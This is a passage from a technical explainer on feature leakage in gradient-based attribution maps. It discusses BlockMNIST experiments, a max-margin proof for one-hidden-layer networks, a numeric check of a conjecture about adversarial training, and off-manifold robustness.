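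It is also unclear how much of the DiffROAR results leakage can explain. If gradients are equally large at the object's location and at other possible locations, they should rank pixels poorly and score near zero. The standard ResNets scored below zero on photographs, which would require smaller gradients on the informative pixels than elsewhere. Leakage may contribute to the negative scores, but BlockMNIST doesn't show such a reversal, since even for the standard ResNet18, more of the top-ranked pixels seem to have been in the digit half.

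### Why a convolutional network can depend on position

BlockMNIST-Top might seem a strange test for a ResNet because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. A network that has learned to recognize digits at the top might be expected to recognize them at the bottom too, so its gradients would be large in both halves, whichever dataset it was trained on.

Shah and colleagues tested this by moving the digit. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top had learned to recognize digits only in the top half of the image. They classified 100% of images correctly with the digit there, but only about 55% with the digit at the bottom, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

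This is no surprise for an MLP, because each pixel has its own weights. A convolutional network can tell positions apart using the image border. Its layers usually pad the border with zeros, so a filter near the edge responds to the padding as well as the picture. Each further layer combines responses from a wider area, called the receptive field, so information about the border spreads inwards. Shah and colleagues argue that a network treats an object the same everywhere only if the object is further from the border than the last layer's receptive field reaches. ResNets have large receptive fields, and every BlockMNIST digit is close to the top or bottom edge.

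They cite Kayhan and van Gemert's *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), which found that convolutional networks learn filters that respond only at particular positions. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are also small compared with a ResNet's receptive field, so ResNets trained on them could depend on position in the same way.

### Other digits, starting weights and attribution methods

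The results don't depend on the choice of 0 and 1. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2 against 4, with 3 against 7, and with all ten digits as separate classes. In each case the standard models had large gradients on both blocks, the robust models had them only on the digit, and always placing the digit on top removed the leakage. For 3 against 7 they trained the robust models with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15 instead of an $\ell_2$ one, so the improvement isn't specific to one norm.

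Noise left over from the random starting weights is also an unlikely cause. Shah and colleagues checked for it on the four image benchmarks, as described in an earlier section, but not on BlockMNIST. The BlockMNIST-Top results largely make up for this, because those networks also started from random weights and ended up with small gradients on the patch.

Leakage isn't limited to the plain gradient. Shah and colleagues tested five other attribution methods on the same kinds of network:

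- Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which earlier sections described. They ran SmoothGrad with three levels of noise.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.
- Occlusion, which covers a small square of the image and measures how much the output changes. They used squares of 5 and 10 pixels.

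On standard models trained on BlockMNIST, all five methods highlighted the patch as well as the digit. On BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always on top, and on robust models, they highlighted only the digit, except for LRP on the ResNet18, which still highlighted the patch in both cases. For some BlockMNIST images, LRP on the standard ResNet18 highlighted only the patch. Shah and colleagues judged these maps by eye, so the comparison shows which methods leak but not how much.

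The occlusion result is the most informative because occlusion uses no gradients and makes much larger changes than the tiny ones a gradient describes. Leakage therefore seems to come mainly from what the standard network has learned, and computing the map differently doesn't remove it.

### The counterfactual reading

A large gradient in the null block may correctly show where changes to the image would affect the output. A standard network has learned to recognize digits in both halves, so its output might well change if someone began to draw a digit over the null patch, even though the patch contains nothing informative now.

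In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which a map is right to highlight an empty place. Every image has a watermark, on the top edge in the positive class and on the bottom edge in the negative class. A model can predict "negative" because the top edge has no watermark, so a test that accepts only the edge with the watermark would wrongly reject a map that highlights the empty top edge. They therefore accept attributions anywhere in the "joint effective region", which covers all the places that the dataset's designer might have altered in an image of any class. Applied to BlockMNIST, this rule would count both halves as correct, so no gradient map could fail.

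But BlockMNIST differs from the watermark case. An empty top edge reveals the class of a watermarked image, whereas the patch half of a BlockMNIST image reveals nothing about whether the digit is a 0 or a 1. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, give a definition that separates the two cases. They divide each image $x$ into signal and distractor by a mask $m(x)$, which is 1 on the signal and 0 elsewhere. It is the smallest mask that meets two conditions:

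$$p(y \mid x \odot m(x)) = p(y \mid x)$$
$$p(y \mid x \odot (1 - m(x))) = p(y)$$

The first condition means the signal alone gives the same class probabilities as the whole image. The second means the remaining pixels give no information about the class. For the watermarked images, the mask must include both edges, because either edge would reveal the class if left out. For a BlockMNIST image, the mask lies entirely within the digit half, so by this definition a gradient on the patch highlights a distractor.

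Zhou and colleagues' rule would still be fair for one kind of BlockMNIST model, a network that checks both halves for a 1 and outputs 0 if it finds none. When the image shows a 0, the absence of a 1 in the patch half is part of the reason for that output. This can't fully explain why the standard models' gradients highlighted the patch, because they also did so in images of a 1.

Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient's behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but reply that people typically use attribution maps to find the regions of a given image most relevant to the prediction. Someone who sees large gradients on the patch will conclude that the network relied on it, although blanking the patch leaves the prediction unchanged.

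People also use attribution maps to predict how a model's output would change if the image changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes this use as common and shows that it can go badly wrong with methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if a map's scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. For such methods, a positive score doesn't in general imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

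The plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes only, and drawing a digit is a large change. The robust models also use digits in either half, so a digit drawn over the patch would presumably change their output too, yet their gradients there are very small. The size of the gradient on the patch is therefore a poor guide to the effect of drawing a digit there. The counterfactual reading does show that the standard gradient accurately measures local sensitivity, but it doesn't support assumption (A), which is about relevance to the prediction the model actually made.

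### Later datasets with known informative pixels

BlockMNIST consists of simple images with a sharp line between the informative and uninformative halves. Later researchers planted known information in more realistic images.

A network may ignore the planted information. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which each animal always appeared on a particular background. A network trained on it could reach high accuracy using either the background or the animal alone, so a correct map might not highlight only the background.

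Their solution was to make the original labels useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with random ones, and then altered every image whose new label was positive. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, extra pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue, usually in only part of the image. Only the alteration now predicts the label, so a network that is right much more than half the time must be using it. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, 70% of which reached more than 95% accuracy, and scored the maps of those networks by the share of the total attribution that falls in the region $F$ where alterations can occur:

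$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A correct map should have a value near 100%, and a random map should have a value equal to the region's share of the image.

None of the five methods tested, which included the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered regions. The best was SHAP, which estimates a region's contribution by averaging over many combinations of visible and hidden regions. It placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. For most methods and alterations, this share rose only slightly or erratically during training, even as the networks became more accurate and so relied more on the alteration.

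The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts "negative" by default when there is none, which leaves little for a map to show. In another experiment they kept some of the original labels, so the birds were partly informative and less of the attribution had to fall on the alteration. The plain gradient stayed within the theoretically allowed range only when the alteration was a watermark, and only in images that had one.

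Bhalla and colleagues made two datasets in which the informative pixels move from image to image, as in BlockMNIST. Hard MNIST places a large digit at a random position on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise, and only the large digit determines the class. The other dataset consists of chest X-rays, some normal and some showing pneumonia. The researchers added a small, barely visible patch of noise at a random position in every normal X-ray. When they moved the noise to the pneumonia images, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied entirely on the noise.

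If an image has $n$ informative pixels, they compare these with the $n$ top-ranked pixels. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. With 100 informative pixels, for example, a ranking that finds 21 of them scores 21/179, or 0.117. These are the average scores for ResNet18 networks:

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
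| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| GradCAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |

The plain gradient highlighted roughly a fifth of the informative pixels on Hard MNIST and about 3% on the X-rays. FullGrad, which adds contributions from the network's bias terms to the input gradient, did much better on the same networks. A standard network's gradients can therefore contain more information about where the informative pixels are than the plain gradient map shows.

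Bhalla and colleagues' method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), alternates between finding a small mask that preserves the network's output when a uniform colour replaces everything outside it, and adjusting the network so that this replacement changes its output even less. The tuned networks gave the same predictions as the originals on at least 99.5% of images. Bhalla and colleagues argue that attribution methods highlight uninformative features because ordinary networks aren't robust to the erasure of distractors. Adversarial training aims instead for robustness to small changes at any pixel.

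The table doesn't prove that the tuning made the difference, because DiET both changes the network and replaces the gradient with a learned mask. The BlockMNIST results are a reason to doubt that robustness to erasure would be enough to make plain gradients highlight the informative half. The standard networks' gradients highlighted the uninformative patch, even though the networks kept their predictions when Shah and colleagues blanked it.

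Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report results for adversarially trained networks. As of October 2026, no one appears to have used a later dataset with known informative pixels to compare the plain gradients of standard and robust models, though such a comparison may exist. The direct evidence that robust models' gradients highlight the informative pixels therefore still comes from BlockMNIST and the simplified version that Shah and colleagues analysed mathematically.

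## A one-hidden-layer network in which feature leakage can be proved

The BlockMNIST experiments show feature leakage in a few trained networks. Shah and colleagues also prove that it occurs in a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of that data. Among the networks that classify the data correctly, standard training favours one that adds up evidence from every place the signal can appear, like the toy classifier $f = a + b$ in the previous section. Its gradient therefore can't show which place holds the signal in a particular data point.

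### The simplified data

Each data point is a row of $d$ blocks, and each block is a list of $\tilde d$ numbers. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is a fixed vector $u^*$ of length 1, multiplied by the label, and it appears in one block $j$ chosen at random from the first half of the row:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\; \eta g_2,\; \dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \dots,\; \eta g_d\,], \qquad j \in \{1, \dots, d/2\}$$

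The vectors $g_i$ are random noise of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets its strength. Shah and colleagues call the first $d/2$ blocks task-relevant because each holds the signal in some data points. The other $d/2$ blocks contain only noise.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* compares the noise blocks to the null patch in BlockMNIST. But the digit could have appeared where the null patch is, so the patch is more like a task-relevant block that happens to be empty. The noise blocks are more like the lower half of a BlockMNIST-Top image, where no digit ever appears.

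### Where standard training ends up

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has input weights $r$, a bias $b$ and an output weight $w$, and contributes $w\,\phi(r \cdot x + b)$ to the output, where $\phi(t) = \max(0, t)$. With infinitely many units, it is easier to describe the network by the distribution $\nu$ of their parameters than to list the units. The output is then an average over that distribution:

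$$f(\nu, x) = \mathbb{E}_{(w,r,b) \sim \nu}\big[\,w\,\phi(r \cdot x + b)\,\big]$$

The sign of $f$ is the predicted label, and the loss is $\log(1 + \exp(-y f))$.

Many such networks classify every data point correctly, so the result depends on which one training produces. These networks can be compared by their margin, the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the training data. A positive margin means the network classifies every point correctly, and a larger margin means it is more confident on the hardest point.

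Gradient descent favours large margins because this loss never quite reaches zero. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains the linear case. Once a model separates the classes, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. Suppose one direction has a margin of 0.2 and another 0.3. If both are scaled by 50, the loss on the hardest point is about 0.00005 for the first and 0.0000003 for the second. The weights end up pointing in the direction with the largest margin.

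Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If training converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier

$$\nu^* = \arg\max_{\nu}\; \min_{(x,y)}\; y\, f(\nu, x)$$

where every unit in $\nu$ satisfies $w^2 + \|r\|^2 + b^2 = 1$. Without this restriction, one could raise the margin just by making the weights larger.

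Chizat and Bach's result assumes convergence, and they describe proving it as an open question. The result also requires the initial units to point in all directions, and the full proof needs a smoother unit than the ReLU, such as the squared ReLU. For plain ReLU networks, which Shah and colleagues study, Chizat and Bach prove only a first step, under an assumption they consider "arguably too strong". However, their simulations with 1,000 ReLU units fit the theory well.

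The theory also gives no estimate of how long training takes to approach the limit it describes. In one simulation that started from large random weights, the network first approached the classifier that a linearised version of the network would learn, and reached the max-margin classifier only later. A network that stops training early may therefore not be close to the limit.

### Theorem 1

Shah and colleagues apply this limit to their simplified data. Theorem 1 states that if $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has two properties at every data point:

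- It has the same non-zero length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks.
- It is zero in each of the other $d/2$ blocks.

The gradient therefore shows which blocks can hold the signal, but not which of them holds it in a given input. In this network the loss gradient is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by a number, so ranking the blocks by either gradient gives the same order.

This agrees with the gradients of the standard networks on BlockMNIST and BlockMNIST-Top.

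The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. Other max-margin classifiers might leak less, and Chizat and Bach's result doesn't specify which one training reaches if there are several. In the small example below, we can check that there is only one max-margin classifier.

### Ten coordinates with the signal in the third

Take ten blocks of one number each, with $u^* = 1$ and no noise. Every data point then consists of nine zeros and a single +1 or −1, which is in one of the first five coordinates and equals the label. With label +1 and the signal in coordinate 3, the data point is

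$$x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

Write $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. The classifier that Shah and colleagues construct in the proof has two kinds of unit, in equal shares. With $z = (1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0)$, their parameters $(w, r, b)$ are

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2},\; \tfrac{z}{\sqrt{12}},\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2},\; -\tfrac{z}{\sqrt{12}},\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\right)$$

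so the output is

$$f(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, 1+s) - \max(0,\, 1-s)}{2\sqrt{24}}$$

For $s$ between −1 and 1 this simplifies to $s/\sqrt{24}$. The data point above has $s = 1$, so its output is about 0.204, which is also the margin.

The output depends only on the sum, so a small change to any of the first five coordinates has the same effect. All five get the same gradient and the last five get zero. (At $s = 1$ the second kind of unit is exactly at the point where it switches off, so the slope is different for slightly larger and slightly smaller values of $s$. On either side, though, it is the same for all five coordinates.)

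Ranking by gradient magnitude therefore gives the signal the same rank as four empty coordinates. Multiplying each gradient entry by its input value would fix this, but only because the empty coordinates have value zero. The null patch in BlockMNIST isn't blank, and Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by pixel values, still highlighted it.

The classifier is also easy to attack because it depends on the sum. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower all five coordinates at once, which changes $s$ from 1 to $1 - 5\varepsilon$. The prediction flips once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/5, although the signal has size 1. With 500 possible positions instead of five, the limit would be 1/500. The equal slopes that cause the leakage also let the attacker add up many small changes.

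### Why the sum has the largest margin

Shah and colleagues prove the theorem with an optimality test from Chizat and Bach. A classifier has the largest margin if someone can assign weights to the data points so that two conditions hold:

1. Only points with the smallest value of $y f(x)$ get any weight.
2. On the weighted data, no unit of the allowed size would score higher than the units already in the classifier. A unit's score is the weighted average of $y$ times its contribution to the output.

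In the ten-coordinate case there are ten possible data points, and equal weights work. The first condition holds because $y f(x)$ is 0.204 for all ten. For the second, consider a unit with unequal weights on the first five coordinates. Replacing two of these weights by their average doesn't lower the score, and it shortens $r$. The remaining parameters can then grow, which raises the score. Equal weights are therefore best, and what remains is to decide how many of the five coordinates the unit should use. With the best choice of bias, a unit that uses $m$ of them scores $m/(10\sqrt{m+1})$:

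| Coordinates used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.071 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.204 |

A unit that uses one coordinate contributes only when the signal is in that coordinate, which happens a fifth of the time. A unit that uses all five has to divide its limited size among them, but it contributes for every data point of its class, and this gain outweighs the loss from dividing.

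The same calculation shows that the leaking classifier is the only max-margin classifier in this example, although Shah and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Every unit in a max-margin classifier must reach 0.204, and only the two kinds of unit given above do. The two kinds must also occur in equal shares, since otherwise one of the labels would have a smaller margin. So if Chizat and Bach's conditions hold, standard training must converge to the leaking classifier.

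The general proof must also handle noise. The noise can lower the total signal in the first $d/2$ blocks by at most $\eta d/2$, which is less than 0.05 when $\eta < 1/(10d)$, so adding up the blocks still reliably gives the label.

### Conjecture 1 and Lemma 1

Shah and colleagues state, citing a personal communication from Chizat, that adversarial training ends at the classifier with the largest margin on the attacked points if training converges and the inner attack always finds the worst change within the budget $\varepsilon$. They couldn't work out that classifier explicitly, even without noise and with one-dimensional blocks, so they offer a conjecture.

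Giving each coordinate its own units does not stop the leakage unless those units also switch off when their coordinate is empty. Five pairs of units without biases add up to $s$ again, because $\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, -x_i) = x_i$.

Conjecture 1 gives each of the first $d/2$ coordinates a pair of units with negative biases:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2},\; \tfrac{3}{\sqrt{20}}\,e_i,\; -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2},\; -\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{20}}\,e_i,\; -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\right)$$

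Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The conjecture is that this is a max-margin classifier for adversarial training in the $\ell_\infty$ norm when $\varepsilon$ is close to 0.5. For ten coordinates, its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10\sqrt{40}} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(0,\, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\, -3x_i - 1)\big]$$

The bias acts as a threshold. The pair for coordinate $i$ contributes nothing while $x_i$ is between −1/3 and 1/3. When the signal is in coordinate 3, only a unit for that coordinate is active, so small changes to the other coordinates don't affect the output.

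Lemma 1 proves that, for every data point, the loss gradient of the conjectured classifier is non-zero at the signal coordinate and zero everywhere else. The proof requires only the formula for the classifier, but the link to adversarial training depends on the conjecture.

### Networks trained with a budget of 0.35

Shah and colleagues trained three models on the ten-coordinate data: a linear model, a standard network with 10,000 hidden ReLU units, and the same network trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.35. All three classified every test point correctly.

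The linear model's gradient was zero on the five noise coordinates, but it was the same for every data point, so it couldn't show which coordinate contained the signal. The standard network's gradient could vary between data points, but it gave equal weight to all five task-relevant coordinates, as Theorem 1 predicts. The robust network's gradient clearly highlighted the coordinate with the signal.

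A budget of 0.35 is well above the 1/5 at which the sum fails. No linear classifier withstands attacks larger than 1/5 on this data. If its weights are $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$ and the signal is in coordinate $i$, the attack lowers the correct label's lead to $v_i - \varepsilon \sum_j |v_j|$. The smallest of the first five weights is at most a fifth of $\sum_j |v_j|$, so the lead for that coordinate is negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/5. Adversarial training at 0.35 therefore forces the network to use its hidden layer for more than adding up the coordinates.

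In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues inspected the units of adversarially trained networks of width 50,000. Units whose input weights lay mostly along a single coordinate had large output weights, and the biases were mostly negative. Both findings support the general form of the conjecture, in which each unit responds to one coordinate but does not respond to small values. The experiment didn't test the exact weights and biases in the conjecture.

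### Checking the conjecture's numbers

Shah and colleagues don't report a direct check of these weights and biases, but simple arithmetic is enough for one. When the signal is in coordinate 3, the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers that coordinate to $1 - \varepsilon$ and the other four to $-\varepsilon$. The output of the conjectured classifier is then proportional to

$$\max(0,\; 3(1-\varepsilon) - 1) \;-\; 4 \max(0,\; 3\varepsilon - 1)$$

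The first term is what is left of the signal. The second appears once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3, when the attack is large enough to switch on the four units that should stay off. For comparison, replace the threshold of 1/3 with one half, which means changing the input weight to $2/\sqrt{10}$ and the bias to $-1/\sqrt{10}$. The output is then proportional to $\max(0, 2(1-\varepsilon)-1) - 4\max(0, 2\varepsilon-1)$. The three classifiers use different scales, so only the signs in the table are comparable between columns:

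| $\varepsilon$ | Sum of five coordinates | Conjectured classifier (threshold 1/3) | Threshold 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | −0.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

For ten coordinates, the conjectured classifier misclassifies attacked points when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4, while the classifier with a threshold of one half gets them right for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. Between these values, the conjectured classifier has a negative worst-case margin and the other has a positive one, so the conjecture that the first has the largest margin is false as stated in the range it is meant for. With $n$ possible positions, the lower limit of this range is $(n+1)/(3n)$, which falls towards 1/3 as $n$ grows.

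No classifier can withstand attacks of 0.5 or more on this data. At that size, the attacker can move a point with +1 in coordinate 3 and a point with −1 in coordinate 4 to the same point, which has 0.5 in coordinate 3 and −0.5 in coordinate 4. The two original points have opposite labels, so any classifier gets one of them wrong after the attack.

The conjectured classifier is also not optimal at $\varepsilon = 0.35$, although it still classifies every attacked point correctly. Setting the threshold to $\varepsilon$, which is just high enough to keep the four empty coordinates switched off, gives a worst-case margin about 19% larger after accounting for the different scales. This rule gives exactly the conjectured weights at $\varepsilon = 1/3$, so the mention of 0.5 may be a slip. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the rule gives the largest possible margin.

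Lemma 1 is unaffected because it concerns unperturbed data points, where any threshold between 0 and 1 leaves the signal's unit on and all the others off. The gradient is nonzero only at coordinate 3, whether the threshold is 1/3, 0.35 or 1/2. The error is in the predicted size of the biases, and the explanation of why adversarial training could stop leakage doesn't depend on that size.

### Leakage and the negative DiffROAR scores

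On the ten-coordinate data with $k$ = 50%, the standard solution ranks coordinates 1 to 5 in the top half. These always include the signal, so a network retrained on them can reach 100% accuracy. Coordinates 6 to 10 are always zero, so a network retrained on them can only guess. The DiffROAR score is therefore +50 points, the most any ranking can achieve with two equally common classes.

At smaller fractions, the top-ranked set contains only some of the five tied coordinates. With $k$ = 10% and ties broken at random, it contains the signal a fifth of the time. A network retrained on it gets those points right and guesses on the rest, which gives 60% accuracy and a score of +10. The robust solution always ranks the signal first. These are the scores in percentage points:

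| $k$ | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Robust solution | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The standard solution's score is positive at every fraction below 100%, even though its gradient leaks as much as it can. This resembles the results on SVHN, but not the negative scores of the standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. For a score to be negative, the signal must rank below the empty places, and the kind of leakage in Theorem 1 only makes the two tie.

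Shah and colleagues say Theorem 1 shows that standard networks grossly violate assumption (A), the same phrase they use for the negative scores. That description of the theorem is fair if the question is whether the gradient picks out the signal in a given data point. But the theorem doesn't reproduce the reversed order found in photographs, and they don't discuss the difference.

Leakage combined with saturation, where a unit stops responding once its feature is clearly present, could produce negative scores. Suppose a network limits each of the first five coordinates to the range from −1/2 to 1/2 and then adds them up. It still classifies every point correctly. When coordinate 3 contains a 1, it is past the limit and has zero gradient, while the four empty task-relevant coordinates have a gradient of 1. At $k$ = 40%, the top-ranked set is those four coordinates, so a network retrained on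 it can only reach chance accuracy, 50%. The bottom-ranked set contains the signal two thirds of the time, which allows 83% accuracy, so the score is −33 points.

This example shows only that such a combination is possible. The max-margin classifier in Theorem 1 doesn't saturate this way, and it is unknown whether standard ResNets do on photographs.

### Later theory on averaged features

Other researchers have studied how standard training mixes features and what separates them again. Their results are relevant both to what Shah and colleagues proved about standard training and to what they conjectured about adversarial training.

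In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study data in which each input combines a few features from a large dictionary, plus noise. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained in the standard way, becomes almost perfectly accurate on such data but has almost no accuracy under small attacks, even with unlimited training data. During training, each unit picks up a small component, which they call a dense mixture, along the average of the data.

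A dense mixture has little effect on a unit's response to ordinary inputs because only a few features are present at once. Suppose a unit has a stray weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 features. If an input contains ten of these features at strength 0.3, the stray weights change the unit's response by at most 0.03. An $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5 along the mixture changes each feature by only 0.005 but shifts the response by 0.5.

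Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training removes these mixtures and makes the network robust to any change of the same size. The features otherwise change little. In their experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most units' weights after adversarial training were still closely aligned with their weights before it. They also prove that linear classifiers can't become robust on this data. They explain that simple models can't set weak signals to zero, which the thresholds in Conjecture 1 do.

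This result comes closest to proving the conjectured half, since it covers actual adversarial training of a ReLU network. But many features contribute to each label in its data, whereas a single coordinate determines the label in the ten-coordinate data. The theorem also describes networks after limited training, while Conjecture 1 is about the exact classifier in the limit of infinite width and infinite training time.

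Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, come closer to the standard half. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with orthogonal centres and several clusters in each of the two classes. They prove that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer drives every unit's weights towards the average of the cluster centres in one class. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate, but perturbations of size about $\sqrt{d/k}$, ignoring constant factors, can fool it. A network with a separate unit for each cluster can withstand perturbations of size about $\sqrt d$, which is ten times as large for 100 clusters.

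The averaged weights correspond to the vector $z$ in Theorem 1. In the ten-coordinate data, the average of the five points with label +1 is $z/5$. Each proof also avoids some of the other's limitations. Li and colleagues follow plain ReLU networks of finite width through a finite number of training steps, so they don't need to assume convergence. However, they need $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters, before any constant factor. Their simulations still show the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

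The averaged network also has feature leakage. Its formula shows that, for an input from one cluster, the input gradient contains the centres of all the clusters in the same class, with equal weight.

Li and colleagues analyse finer labels as a remedy instead of adversarial training. They prove that if the network has to predict the cluster and not only the class, standard gradient descent gives each cluster its own units, and the network then withstands attacks of size about $\sqrt d$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ResNet18 networks trained on all ten classes were more robust at a two-class task than those trained on only the two merged classes.

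In the theorem's setting, the gradient of the predicted cluster's logit points along that cluster's centre alone. If features also separate this way in practice, finer labels should reduce leakage without any adversarial training. One could test this on BlockMNIST by training a standard network to predict the digit's position as well as its value, which makes four classes instead of two. The network's gradients on the null patch should then shrink.

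Neither paper settles Shah and colleagues' conjecture. Li and colleagues prove what they label "Conjecture 1", but that conjecture comes from a 2024 paper by Min and Vidal and concerns averaging under standard training. As of October 2026, no proof or correction of the conjecture about adversarial training seems to have appeared, though one may exist. Leakage in the standard solution is proved, at least in the infinite-width limit. The evidence that adversarial training removes it from this network comes from experiments and from similar results for other data.

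## Why robust models' gradients follow the object: off-manifold robustness

In the ten-coordinate data, the signal occupies one coordinate and the rest are empty. In a photograph, the object covers many pixels and the background also varies, so we need a more general argument to explain why robust models' gradients follow the object. That argument starts with how those gradients look to a person.

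### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues saw the outlines of objects in the gradients of robust models, but called their experiments "only exploratory". They compared loss gradients by eye on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the gradients. They also ran projected gradient descent from test images to raise the loss, allowing much larger perturbations than in training. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for standard models, but often looked like images of another class for robust models.

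Researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for more than one thing. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish gradient maps that highlight what a person would notice from gradients that produce recognisable features when someone repeatedly changes an image in their direction.

In 2019, Etmann and colleagues linked robustness to the alignment between the gradient and the image itself. For a linear two-class score $w \cdot x$ with no constant term, simple geometry makes the link exact. The distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary is

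$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $w$ is the input gradient and $\theta$ is its angle to the image. If $x = (3, 4)$, a gradient in the same direction puts the boundary at distance 5, while a gradient of (1, 0) puts it at distance 3. A deep network follows this rule only as far as it behaves like a linear function near the image. Alignment of this kind also counts resemblance to the background, so it doesn't test assumption (A).

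Kaur, Cohen and Lipton asked in the same year whether the effect was specific to adversarial training. They checked whether following the gradient produced features of the chosen class and, according to Srinivas and colleagues, found that it also did under randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. An explanation therefore can't depend on the details of projected gradient descent, and has to cover other ways of making a network insensitive to small changes.

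### The manifold and its tangent directions

In their tilting conjecture, Kim and colleagues had already proposed that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the image manifold, the small set of pixel combinations that look like real images. To turn this idea into a definition, Srinivas and colleagues treat the manifold as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Some small changes to an image keep it on the surface, such as dimming the light or turning a cat's head slightly. The directions of these changes make up the tangent space at that image. Changing each pixel independently at random almost always moves the image off the surface.

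Let $u$ be random noise added to an image $x$, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space. A model output $f$ has off-manifold robustness at level $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

Let $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$ be the part of the gradient that lies in the tangent space. The gradient has on-manifold alignment at level $\rho$ if

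$$\frac{\|\nabla f - \nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2} \le \rho$$

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios become equal as normally distributed noise shrinks to zero. Suppose an image has two values, the manifold runs along the first axis, and the gradient is (3, 1). Noise $(u_1, u_2)$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction changes the output by about $3u_1 + u_2$, whose mean square is $10\sigma^2$. The off-manifold part of the noise changes it by about $u_2$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2$, so the first ratio is 1/10. The off-manifold part of the gradient is (0, 1). Its squared length is 1, and the full gradient's is 10, so the second ratio is also 1/10.

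The proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion, so for larger noise the result depends on how sharply the manifold curves. The tilted classifier from the ROAR section, with gradient (1, 10), has an off-manifold share of 100/101. After adversarial training, its gradient is (1, 0) and that share is zero.

Feature leakage also fits this description. The patch in BlockMNIST varies only in position, so altering its pixels without moving the digit produces an image unlike any in the dataset. A large gradient on the patch therefore means that the model is sensitive to changes that leave the manifold.

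### The best possible classifier

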